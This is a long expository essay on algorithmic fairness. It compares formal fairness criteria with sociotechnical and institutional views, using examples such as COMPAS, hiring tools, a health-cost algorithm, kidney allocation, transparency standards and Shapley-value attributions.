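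The remedies also come from studies of technology. The sociologist John Law used the term "heterogeneous engineering" for designing the human and technical parts of a system together. Madeleine Akrich, an anthropologist, studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for its electricity. Selbst and colleagues conclude that designers should state the intended use of their code and its limits. They also turn the traps into a checklist that designers work through in reverse order. For a pretrial risk tool, designers would first ask whether the county needs one, then run a pilot study to see how judges respond. They would give defence lawyers a formal chance to contest the score and check that the tool's assumptions hold in that county. Finally, they would still specify fairness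 formally, but would apply the criterion to the judge's decision to detain or release rather than to the score alone.

### What parity leaves out

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that researchers study too small a part of the decision system and also ask too narrow a question about it. He co-wrote a textbook on fair machine learning, an experience he calls an "exercise in disillusionment". His essay appears alongside Mitchell's chapter in the collection edited by Nyholm and colleagues.

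Narayanan asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of their COMPAS scores if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in the tool. A defendant could still object that the state was locking them up for something they hadn't done, and so failing to treat them as a responsible person. They might be unable to understand or challenge the score. Jailing many people from one neighbourhood also harms others who live there. None of these objections depends on a comparison between Black and white defendants, so equal error rates would not answer them. Narayanan argues that the comparison between groups has crowded out debate about whether pretrial detention is just, though he doesn't claim to have shown that it is unjust.

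The thought experiment shows that parity between groups is not enough for justice. Whether it shows anything about fairness is less clear, because someone could say that detaining people for predicted crimes is unjust but not unfair if it is done equally across groups. Narayanan would probably consider this a dispute about wording, since he objects that people use fairness as a stand-in for justice and then stop once they have measured it.

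Better data can help answer the neglected question of whether detention is justified at all. Narayanan cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people that dangerous. A bias audit of the same tools could not have shown this, because it would only have compared one group of defendants with another.

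Narayanan's second example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. Some products score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on games such as deciding when to pop a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool, Retorio, found that it gave the same recording a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. A tool that ranked applicants at random would satisfy demographic parity on average, and would pass an audit that checked only for parity.

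Narayanan thinks that such a tool would still harm applicants by making them perform for a machine, and that those harmed would mostly be people applying for low-paid work in shops and call centres. Employers seldom use these tests to hire the software engineers who build them. A fairness criterion that compares applicants within one hiring process can't measure this difference between occupations. He also suspects that the tools distract employers from the flaws in hiring methods that never worked well, which would make bias audits "a bandage for a bandage".

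Narayanan argues that the focus on discrimination has achieved little partly because people often lack a right to appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from faulty data and with no chance to appeal. A scandal over such accusations brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Appeals require staff, and agencies often automate so that they need fewer staff. According to Narayanan, vendors promise full automation when they sell their tools, then respond to errors by pointing to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

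Other cases involve political disagreement. In 2016, Amazon used data to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, and an investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in a chosen area was less than half a white resident's. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. Narayanan calls the result unjust because it perpetuates past inequality, but he doesn't think scholars can settle how much of that inequality Amazon must correct, and he would leave that question to public debate.

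He judges from examples that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm, and he lists some that count against this verdict. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and British police changed a tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such changes. He also concedes that it is hard to test many critics' assumption that small improvements delay deeper reform.

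### Goals in an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning organisations in which software and officials make decisions together. He uses "bureaucracy" neutrally, for any public or private body in which senior people set policy and others apply it to cases. Technologists often imagine that such bodies work in three stages: leaders state their goals, analysts find the policy that best achieves them, and staff carry it out. If so, leaders could hand the last two stages to a learning algorithm and tell it what to maximise.

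The political scientist Charles Lindblom rejected this picture in his 1959 essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that administrators compare a few concrete policies and settle on one, often while disagreeing about why it is good, rather than first agreeing on values and deducing a policy from them. He thought they had no practical alternative, because how much of one value someone will give up for another depends on the options available. For example, an official might accept a few more errors to cut the wait for a benefit from a year to a week, but refuse the same number of errors to save a day. No fixed ranking of speed and accuracy describes this official's values. Lindblom thought officials could discover such preferences, even their own, only by choosing among particular policies.

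If he was right, automation requires an objective that officials can't easily supply, because a learning algorithm needs one before it can produce a policy. Narayanan fears that the most persistent party will provide it, or that developers with no authority over public policy will choose whatever is technically convenient. He says that algorithms for allocating transplant organs have favoured benefits such as lives saved over other moral considerations, including who is more deserving, with little public debate about the change.

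Narayanan also concedes to supporters of formal definitions that an algorithmic bureaucracy has to make its goals explicit, while a traditional one leaves them implicit. Abebe and colleagues counted this as a benefit of computing, because people can challenge a goal once someone has written it down. Narayanan likewise calls for a process that produces goals precise enough to program, reflects a compromise among the people affected, and lets the public see what the goals are. Because of Lindblom's argument, he expects officials to revise the goals as they see what policies the trained models would produce. Kearns and Roth's curve already allows a little of this, since people choose a point on it after seeing the options. Lindblom's argument is therefore compatible with writing a criterion down, as long as people can see its consequences before they settle on it.

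The bureaucracies Narayanan describes also need people who can depart from the rules. A former Facebook moderator recalled a post whose caption implied that the Black child in a white family's photograph was their pet. She could not persuade her manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered insults that depended on a photograph and caption together. Officials who deal with the public usually have discretion in such cases, and how they use it strongly influences a tool's effect on people, as research on judges and risk scores has found. Narayanan therefore wants researchers to measure things that a bias audit omits, such as the cost of handling appeals, and to ask whether an agency could do more good by helping more people than by predicting more precisely who needs help most.

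### Why improving the tool may not improve the system

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for shared assumptions in 310 articles. They found that technical researchers often treat different ideals of fairness as interchangeable and reduce every kind of unfairness to an unequal distribution. These researchers also tend to assume that a method tested in isolation on old data will work elsewhere. Authors with a social perspective often treat all technical methods as one black box and attribute unfairness to a single source, either the algorithm or the people behind it. Some legal scholars idealise human courts, even though people made unfair decisions long before software existed.

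Dolata and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can predict from a technical improvement alone that the whole system will become fairer. Among the invented applicants, suppose an earlier version of the screening tool misses 100 of the 500 qualified people in group A (20%) and 80 of the 200 in group B (40%). A recruiter who knows about the problem reviews group B's rejections and reinstates half of the qualified people among them, so the final false negative rate is 20% in both groups. The vendor then fixes the tool so that it misses only 40 qualified applicants in group B, which makes the tool's own false negative rate 20% for both groups. If nobody tells the recruiter, who still reinstates half of those missed in group B, that group's final rate falls to 10% while group A's stays at 20%.

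Rules can conflict in a similar way. Dolata and colleagues note that a ban on collecting data about race or sex, which legislators may intend as a protection, rules out most of the technical methods for preventing discrimination on those grounds. They also doubt that having an employee sign off on the algorithm's decisions helps much, because people may explain away its output instead of checking it.

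The review makes a theoretical claim about systems whose parts adapt to one another. It does not count how often fairer tools led to fairer results, so it gives no reason to think that improvements usually fail. The claim is still a reason to measure the final decisions after changing the tool.

### The parallel with safety engineering

Engineers have faced a similar problem with accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, whose first lesson is that reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must obey an automated warning or may follow a controller instead. In such a case, the planes may collide because the instructions conflict, even if the warning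 device works correctly and each pilot follows an instruction.

System safety engineers therefore treat safety as an emergent property. Kroll and colleagues explain that such a property is simple to describe for the combined system but needlessly complicated or difficult to describe in terms of its parts. This definition is compatible with weak emergence and leaves room for exact requirements. Engineers first define the losses they want to prevent. They then identify hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and write constraints that keep the system out of those states. A constraint may apply to software, a work schedule or a regulator. Someone has to enforce each constraint and keep checking it because, according to Leveson, systems can be expected to drift towards higher risk.

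Dobbe extends this approach from safety to "other values". His example is a tool that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers may remove some measured bias from its output, but if police still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily, those arrests become data for the next version. The bias arises from a loop between the tool and the police, so engineers can see it only if they draw the system's boundary around both.

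He also examines the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. In system safety, anyone who controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and a model of how the process works. The Dutch authorities could act, but their system did not account for what a false accusation would do to a family. Dobbe argues that if they had included these effects, they could have written constraints against unjustified accusations, including a proper way for families to dispute them.

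Decision systems resemble aircraft in how they can fail: through interactions between parts that each meet their own specification. The parallel also supports a moderate view of bias tests. Kroll and colleagues describe a model's results on fairness benchmarks as testable properties of a component, which are necessary for responsible design but don't establish that the system is safe.

The parallel with safety weakens when engineers have to define the loss. People largely agree on what an accident is, but ProPublica and Northpointe looked at much the same figures and disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong. Dobbe rightly says that safety is also "deeply normative" and that communities understand it differently. But the disagreement about fairness goes much deeper, which is why *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* calls fairness an essentially contested concept. The parallel is therefore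 most useful for wrongs that almost everyone recognises, such as taking away a family's benefits on a false accusation without hearing its side, and less useful for choosing between equal error rates and predictive parity.

Unfairness can also be harder to notice than a crash. A qualified applicant whom a tool wrongly rejects may never find out, and unequal error rates appear only when someone compares many decisions. Safety engineers learn a great deal from reports of near misses, and hiring has no obvious equivalent.

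Another difference concerns blame. Leveson's seventh lesson is that "blame is the enemy of safety", because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. Avoiding blame makes sense when pilots and airlines both want to prevent crashes. But someone who loses a job because of their race has a legal claim against a particular employer, and may reasonably want a finding of fault as well as a better process. Dobbe replies that system safety, combined with the right culture, has improved individual accountability. His evidence comes from aviation and health care, where workers and the public mostly want the same outcome, whereas an employer that saves money by discriminating might not want to learn from its mistakes.

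### Replies to the system view

Every analysis has to leave something out. Selbst and colleagues concede that modeling every person and thing connected to a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. But a model of a risk tool and a judge still omits the police who made the arrest and the prosecutor who chose the charge. A court is part of the criminal justice system, just as a tool is part of the court's procedure. If no part could be fair by itself, we couldn't call a trial fair, yet people regularly do so without obvious confusion. The argument's opening premise therefore looks too strong. A weaker claim, that a fair part does not guarantee a fair whole, avoids this problem and still supports most of the practical advice.

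Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model can itself be unjust. They reject both the "maximalist" view that we should forget about criteria for algorithms and build just societies, and the "minimalist" view that engineers should attend only to performance and leave social costs to policy-makers. Their middle position is "predictive justice", a standard for predictions themselves that differs from the justice of procedures or outcomes. According to the abstract of Lazar's Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI talk of the same title, a model's worse performance for a group that is already systematically disadvantaged can be grounds for moral criticism regardless of its downstream effects. Kroll and colleagues cite a finding that three major facial-recognition classifiers performed far worse on women of colour. On Lazar and Stone's view, critics can object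 to this disparity without knowing how the classifiers will be used.

Selbst and colleagues could answer that this judgement already draws on facts about society, since no test of the software shows which groups are disadvantaged. Lazar and Stone accept that their norms can depend on context, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* is close to both positions, treating the debate as being about when using an algorithm in a given context is fair in the ordinary sense.

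A whole decision system is also harder to test in practice. VeriFair could check neural networks for fairness in minutes, whereas a study of a court may take years, during which judges retire and laws change. Selbst and colleagues recognise that some settings are too complex to model, and recommend "heavy resistance" to new technology there. This caution does harm when the existing process is also bad. Narayanan quotes a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and coauthors, in which replacing judges' bail decisions with algorithmic predictions could have cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A simulation can't show how real judges would use the predictions. But if it is even roughly right, keeping the old system means jailing many people unnecessarily, under judges who haven't passed a fairness test either.

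An audit of final outcomes, like the "bottom line" approach in hiring, is easier because it needs no model of the institution. Explaining a disparity, or predicting how a new tool will change it, is much harder. Formal modeling of whole systems is a separate project.

The system view may also leave nobody answerable. If fairness belongs to the whole system, a vendor can blame the agency that used its tool, the agency can blame the vendor, and an official can say they followed the score. Dolata and colleagues come close to inviting this when they write that responsibility for unfairness cannot be "reduced to a single component". Kroll and colleagues call this danger the problem of many hands, and add that organisations often solve it by blaming whoever is nearest. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated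 system had also failed to identify the victim. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

System safety engineers still see a need for responsibility. Kroll and colleagues point to organisations that spread safety duties widely but assign authority over decisions clearly. They also want records that connect each design choice to a requirement and to the people who approved it, though they warn that these records can become a formality if nobody has the power to act on them. For a hiring tool, a contract could make the vendor responsible for the tool's error rates, the employer for the final offers and a named manager for appeals. The vendor's duty would then be defined by a formal criterion for the tool alone, because a vendor can't reasonably promise how someone else's managers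 will behave.

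## Views that combine formal measures with institutions

A contract that makes a vendor responsible for its tool's error rates and an employer responsible for final offers combines the formal and institutional approaches, but most research keeps them apart. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) reviewed 45 articles from software engineering and 25 from the humanities and social sciences. All the engineering articles defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. The articles from the humanities and social sciences tied fairness to history, structural inequality and power. Some researchers work between these positions, keeping the formal measures but extending them to cover the people who use a tool, treating them as warnings, testing whether they measure the right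 thing, or letting a public process choose them.

### Modelling the people who use the tool

The hiring manager in the earlier example can become part of the formal model. Let D be the tool's recommendation, as before, and let H be the manager's final decision, with 1 for an offer and 0 for a rejection. The false negative rate for the whole process is then

P(H = 0 | Y = 1, G) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G) × P(H = 0 | D = 0, Y = 1, G) + P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) × P(H = 0 | D = 1, Y = 1, G).

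The first product covers qualified people whom the tool rejects, and the second covers those whom the tool selects but the manager turns down. This manager never accepts anyone the tool rejects, and turns down a quarter of the group B applicants the tool selects. Group B's rate is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, while group A's is 0.2.

A designer can also use the formula to see where a repair could work. Even if the tool found every qualified applicant in group B, the manager would still turn down a quarter of them, so group B's rate can't fall below 25%. A designer who could change only the tool would have to make it miss more qualified people in group A to equalise the rates. Changing how the manager treats group B would close the gap without making the tool worse for anyone.

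People who take this approach agree with the critics that auditing the tool alone reveals little about who gets hired, and with the formalists that a criterion can still be stated exactly and checked. But as Selbst and colleagues point out, a model that includes part of one court or company no longer transfers easily to another, and even two courts may have different concerns about fairness. The manager's habits may also change when the tool changes, which would make an estimate based on past decisions wrong.

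Including people also affects how we should interpret trade-offs. Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a trade-off between two properties of a model is not necessarily a trade-off between values, because a model is often only one contributor to a decision. This matters for Kearns and Roth's curve, which many readers take to show that fairness requires a loss of accuracy. Fazelpour illustrates his argument with two models and a human expert who make predictions about two equally common types of case, such as two types of patient. The numbers measure error, so lower is better.

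| Who predicts | Type 1 cases | Type 2 cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second model | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expert with first model | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Expert with second model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first model is more accurate than the second, but the second makes a better partner because it does well on the cases that the expert finds hard. A hospital that chose the first model would therefore get less accurate decisions. The same can happen with fairness or interpretability. For example, a model that is less accurate but easier to understand may help its users make better decisions. The hospital example assumes that someone knows whether the expert or the model is better at each kind of case and assigns cases accordingly, which a busy hospital may not be able to do. Fazelpour also accepts that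 some conflicts between values are real, and that looking at the whole system reveals new ones. For instance, letting more people contest a decision can improve it but also delay it.

### Criteria as warning signs

Another approach is to calculate the fairness criteria routinely and investigate any system that fails one, without requiring every system to pass. The criteria in the COMPAS dispute depend only on people's group, the score or decision they received, and what they later did. Two employers could have identical figures even though one rejects women out of spite and the other receives applications from women whose schools prepared them badly. An investigator would have reason to look at both employers, but would need evidence beyond the figures to tell them apart.

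*Fairness in Machine Learning*, the user guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, describes equal error rates as a possible "diagnostic" for harm. Fairlearn can also force a model to satisfy such criteria, so its users have to decide whether to use them as diagnostics or as constraints.

That decision matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) calls fairness metrics "simplistic operationalizations" of richer ideas about equality, and argues that optimising them doesn't always distribute benefits and burdens as equally as people wanted. Its main example is a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions for each group until the groups' error rates match.

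A crude adjustment of this kind can harm one group without helping the other. The screening tool misses 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 40% in group B. Its vendor could bring both rates to 40% by randomly rejecting a quarter of the people the tool selects from group A. A hundred qualified people in group A would lose their chance, and nobody in group B would gain one. Someone who treated the original gap as a warning would instead ask why the tool misses so many qualified people in group B, and might find that it undervalues certain colleges.

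A fairness criterion can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a simple model in which lending affects borrowers' later credit scores. In their simulations, repaying a loan raised a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so on average a loan raised scores only for borrowers with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. To satisfy demographic parity, it may have to lend to more people, with lower chances. Their scores will tend to rise if their chances are between 67% and 80%, but fall if their chances are below 67%.

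The four-fifths rule already works as a warning, since an employer with a low impact ratio may still justify its test. Even if it does, as Selbst and colleagues explain, the challenger can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. This arrangement gives formalists regular measurement and gives critics an inquiry into facts the ratio leaves out. But an employer that treats the ratio as a target and keeps it just above the threshold may never face the inquiry.

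### Measuring what nobody can observe

A gap in a fairness measure is a useful warning only if the measure captures something that matters. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) approach this problem in *Measurement and Fairness* with methods from the social sciences. Social scientists use the term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a patient's need for care or the fairness of a decision. They infer constructs from what they can observe, which always requires assumptions.

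Researchers test a measure of a construct for reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results as long as the construct hasn't changed. One respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the scoring model was unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to, in a way that is meaningful and useful.

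An algorithm used in American health care shows how a measure can fail on validity. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra care to those with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's costs. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019). They found that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

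Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and the algorithm had problems with at least three of them:

- **Content validity:** A measure should cover the construct and leave out other things. Costs reflect a patient's access to care as well as their health.
- **Discriminant validity:** A measure should not be related to other constructs in ways that the construct itself is not. Only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although racial disparities in health would lead one to expect a larger share.
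- **Predictive validity:** A measure should help predict other facts that are related to the construct. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health.

A standard fairness audit might have missed this, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The algorithm was therefore roughly calibrated by race for the outcome it predicted. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to ask whether cost was the right outcome to predict.

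The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. To test the effect of switching to a better measure of need, Obermeyer and colleagues separately trained new models on different outcomes. The Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1% when the model predicted total cost to 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. But a count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

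The case also supports Fazelpour's argument about trade-offs. If a hospital judges accuracy by how well a model predicts costs, selecting more Black patients seems to sacrifice accuracy for fairness. If it judges accuracy by how well the model identifies need, the same change can improve both. Fazelpour concludes that when a measure is less valid for one group, people should fix the measure before they debate how much accuracy to give up. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) similarly argues that accuracy is always relative to the output variable someone has chosen.

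Jacobs and Wallach apply the same reasoning to fairness itself. Two people who agree on what fairness means can still disagree about how to measure it, and evidence may settle their dispute. But Jacobs and Wallach think recent debates over fairness criteria are about what fairness means. These are disagreements about values, and putting them in mathematical terms makes it harder for the people affected to take part. Their approach gives formalists a disciplined way to improve a measure. They also concede to critics that validity is "always a matter of degree" and depends partly on what happens when people use the measure. Their approach doesn't determine whose understanding of fairness an institution should adopt.

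### Letting a public process choose the formula

One answer is to make that choice through a process that people regard as legitimate, and to keep the result open to revision. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how this worked for the American rules on who receives a kidney from a deceased donor. Kidneys are scarce, so a computer ranks the patients on the waiting list whenever one becomes available. The old rules ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited. Many patients thought this was fair, but a kidney that could last for decades might go to someone likely to live only a few more years.

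Surgeons, patients, data analysts and officials worked on a new system for allocating donated kidneys between 2004 and 2014. An early proposal gave great weight to how many more years a patient could expect to live with a transplant than on dialysis. This objective was exact and had obvious moral appeal, but it would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones, and people objected at public meetings. A later plan to match most donors and recipients by age raised concerns about federal age discrimination law.

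The rules that took effect in December 2014 were a compromise. The 20% of kidneys expected to last longest went first to the 20% of candidates expected to live longest after a transplant. The survival prediction used a patient's age, time on dialysis, diabetes status and any previous transplant. Waiting time remained important for the other kidneys, but it was now counted from when a patient began dialysis, even if they joined the list much later. This helped Black patients, who often joined late.

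Robinson stresses that the process included public participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. Analysts simulated how each proposal would affect patients, so people could debate its likely effects before anyone adopted it. They then monitored the actual effects. The transplant network has since changed the rules again. In 2022 it banned a formula that had delayed Black patients' eligibility by rating their kidney function as better than that of otherwise similar patients. It later required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

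Selbst and colleagues object to designers who fix one definition of fairness in code without a transparent process, and the kidney rules largely meet that objection. The rules are also a partial exception to Narayanan's complaint that transplant algorithms came to favour medical benefit with little public debate, since here the debate reduced the weight given to medical benefit. Formalists can point out that the result was still an exact formula. However, the process took ten years, and an employer choosing a hiring tool is unlikely to consult applicants for that long. Medical professionals were also much better placed than most patients to follow the technical arguments. The formula ranks only people on the list, so it can't help a patient whose doctor never referred them.

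Courts also decide what counts as unequal treatment. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that European Union equality law depends too much on context to be reduced to a fixed test. Judges decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large a gap matters and which evidence to accept. Wachter and colleagues still propose a common statistic for courts to start from, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of rejections with its share of acceptances, within categories relevant to the case.

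For example, suppose 400 women and 400 men apply to a company. For sales jobs, 100 women and 300 men apply, and the company makes offers to half of each group. For research jobs, 300 women and 100 men apply, and it makes offers to one in ten of each group. Overall, women receive 57% of the rejections but only 33% of the offers. Women receive 25% of both the rejections and the offers in sales, and 75% of both in research, so the conditional disparity is zero.

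A judge would still have to decide whether to compare applicants within each type of job, which would be a poor comparison if the company had steered women towards research. An employer could also demand a degree that the job doesn't need, then ask the court to compare only applicants with degrees. Wachter and colleagues want the statistic to help judges and system developers see a possible problem, but the judge must still decide whether the comparison is right and whether the employer has justified any gap.

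### Searching a hiring process for hazards

Courts usually become involved after someone has suffered harm. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from safety engineering to look for problems earlier. Analysts interview the staff and draw a diagram of the process, including its decision points and exceptions. They then mark the steps where unfair treatment could arise and rate each hazard's likelihood and impact. For each hazard, they identify the next decision it could affect and propose a change, such as adding an independent reviewer.

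The researchers tried the method on hiring at a Belgian machinery company with about 2,000 staff and a Swiss university school with about 150. They found 15 hazards at the company, affecting about 27% of the elements in its hiring process, and 14 at the school, affecting about 17%. Many did not involve software. For instance, the company could bypass its normal procedure for exceptional hires, and reviewers at both organisations might favour people with familiar backgrounds. A newer hazard was that the school used a language model to write interview questions, which might give an advantage to candidates who had practised with the same model.

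These results show that the method can produce specific suggestions for real organisations, but they also suggest that the list of hazards depends on who does the analysis. Two analysts first worked separately, and only 7 of the company's 15 hazards and 6 of the school's 14 appeared on both their lists. They agreed on the rest after discussion. Broccia and colleagues did not carry out the proposed changes or measure whether hiring became fairer.

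### Who decides when a warning has been answered?

Managers at the two organisations judged whether each hazard was real and whether they could adopt the proposed change. At the school, they rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing the process, because one of them was. They were probably right, since they knew the process better than the analysts. At the company, the human resources director agreed that a CV's layout could influence reviewers, and called this hazard "super realistic". But she rejected a standard application form because it would make hiring less personal. That may be a good reason, but the researchers didn't ask any candidates whether they agreed.

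A formal constraint partly avoids this problem. If the law requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8, a tool with a ratio of 0.64 fails, however its owner explains it. If a low ratio is only a warning sign, someone has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and that person often works for the owner. A vendor that builds an end-to-end model can choose which people's behaviour to include. The users of the health algorithm could have gone on treating cost as an adequate measure of need if outside researchers hadn't obtained the data. Judges and public bodies are more independent, but a judge can rule only on cases that someone brings.

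Gansky and Mcdonald argue in *CounterFAccTual* that much research on fairness takes for granted institutions that don't work well. They examine proposals to attach detailed documentation to data sets and models. This documentation would help a person whose rights a system had violated only if that person knew which system was involved, obtained its documentation and used it in a dispute before a body that could enforce a remedy. Most of the proposals are aimed at developers and operators instead. This is a serious objection to relying on warnings in hiring, where rejected applicants may not even know that an employer used a tool. It applies less to the kidney rules, because a national body collects records of the results and can change the formula.

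An institution can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who must respond to a warning, who judges the response and what happens if it is inadequate. For example, a gap of more than five percentage points in false negative rates could trigger an investigation in which an outside reviewer assesses the employer's explanation. If the reviewer did not accept the explanation within 90 days, the employer would have to stop using the tool. An inspector could check from the records whether everyone had followed these rules, but not whether the reviewer had judged the explanation well.

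## Two accounts of transparency: disclosure and understanding

To judge an employer's explanation of a gap in error rates, an outside reviewer has to find out how the tool works and how the employer uses it. The employer could hand over the source code, a list of the factors that counted most, or a plain account of why it set the tool up as it did. Engineers who want to specify transparency formally try to define what a system or its documents must provide. Their critics think transparency exists only when a particular person can understand what happened and do something about it.

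### Levels that an inspector can test

IEEE, an international association of engineers, has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021. It covers physical machines, such as care robots, and software, such as programs that recommend whom to lend to. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the standard sets out five levels of transparency for each category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent, that can be assessed objectively. The categories are users, the general public and bystanders, agencies that certify safety, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

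For users, the lowest level requires accessible information about how the system works in general. Level 3 requires a function that lets users request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, users must be able to ask what the system would do in a given situation. The standard doesn't specify which level a system must reach. A hospital's contract for a care robot could require level 3 for patients and level 5 for accident investigators, and an inspector could then test the robot against both levels.

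The drafters defined transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. But the test at level 3 is mostly about whether the function exists and works, so a lending program could pass even if bank clerks regularly misread its explanations. The user here is also the clerk, not the rejected borrower. None of the five groups consists specifically of people subject to the decisions, so the borrower would presumably count as a member of the public or have to rely on a lawyer.

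### What makes a model interpretable

Computer scientists often call a model "interpretable" when a person can make sense of how it works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that they used the word without agreeing on its meaning, and he distinguished several properties it could refer to. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a single best solution. Lipton put after-the-fact explanations, such as a written justification or a set of similar past cases, in a separate category because they can be informative without showing how the model works.

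These properties don't always go together. A scorecard that adds up points for five questions is simulatable, but one with 5,000 questions is not, even though both use only addition. Lipton therefore rejected the common assumption that simple types of model are always easier to interpret than neural networks. He also warned that the weight on a single input can mislead. In a model of flu risk, vaccination might have a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. A patient who saw only a positive weight might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

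An agency could easily specify simulatability formally, for example by limiting a model to ten questions, each worth a whole number of points. But it would have to choose the limit with some reader in mind, because whether a model is simulatable depends partly on the person using it. A calculation that takes a statistician a minute may be too hard for someone who struggles with arithmetic.

### Dividing a score among its causes

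When a model is too complex to simulate, developers often explain each result with a feature attribution, which gives every input a share of the credit or blame. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members.

Suppose a lender's tool scores applicants using their debts and time in their current job. An applicant with debts of £9,000 and six months in the job scores 20. The lender compares her with a reference applicant with debts of £1,000 and ten years in the job, who scores 70.

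| Debts | Time in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | ten years | 70 |
| £9,000 | ten years | 50 |
| £1,000 | six months | 60 |
| £9,000 | six months | 20 |

The task is to divide the 50-point difference between the two inputs. If we start from the reference applicant and change the debts first, the score falls by 20, from 70 to 50. If we change the job first and the debts second, the debts lower the score by 40, from 60 to 20. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

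debts: (−20 − 40) / 2 = −30

time in job: (−10 − 30) / 2 = −20

This formula appeals to formalists because Shapley proved that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms. The shares must add up to the whole difference (completeness). Two inputs that have the same effect in every combination must get the same share, and an input that never affects the score must get nothing. If a score is the sum of two other scores, each input's share must be the sum of its shares in those two (linearity). Anyone who accepts these axioms and the reference applicant must therefore accept the resulting shares.

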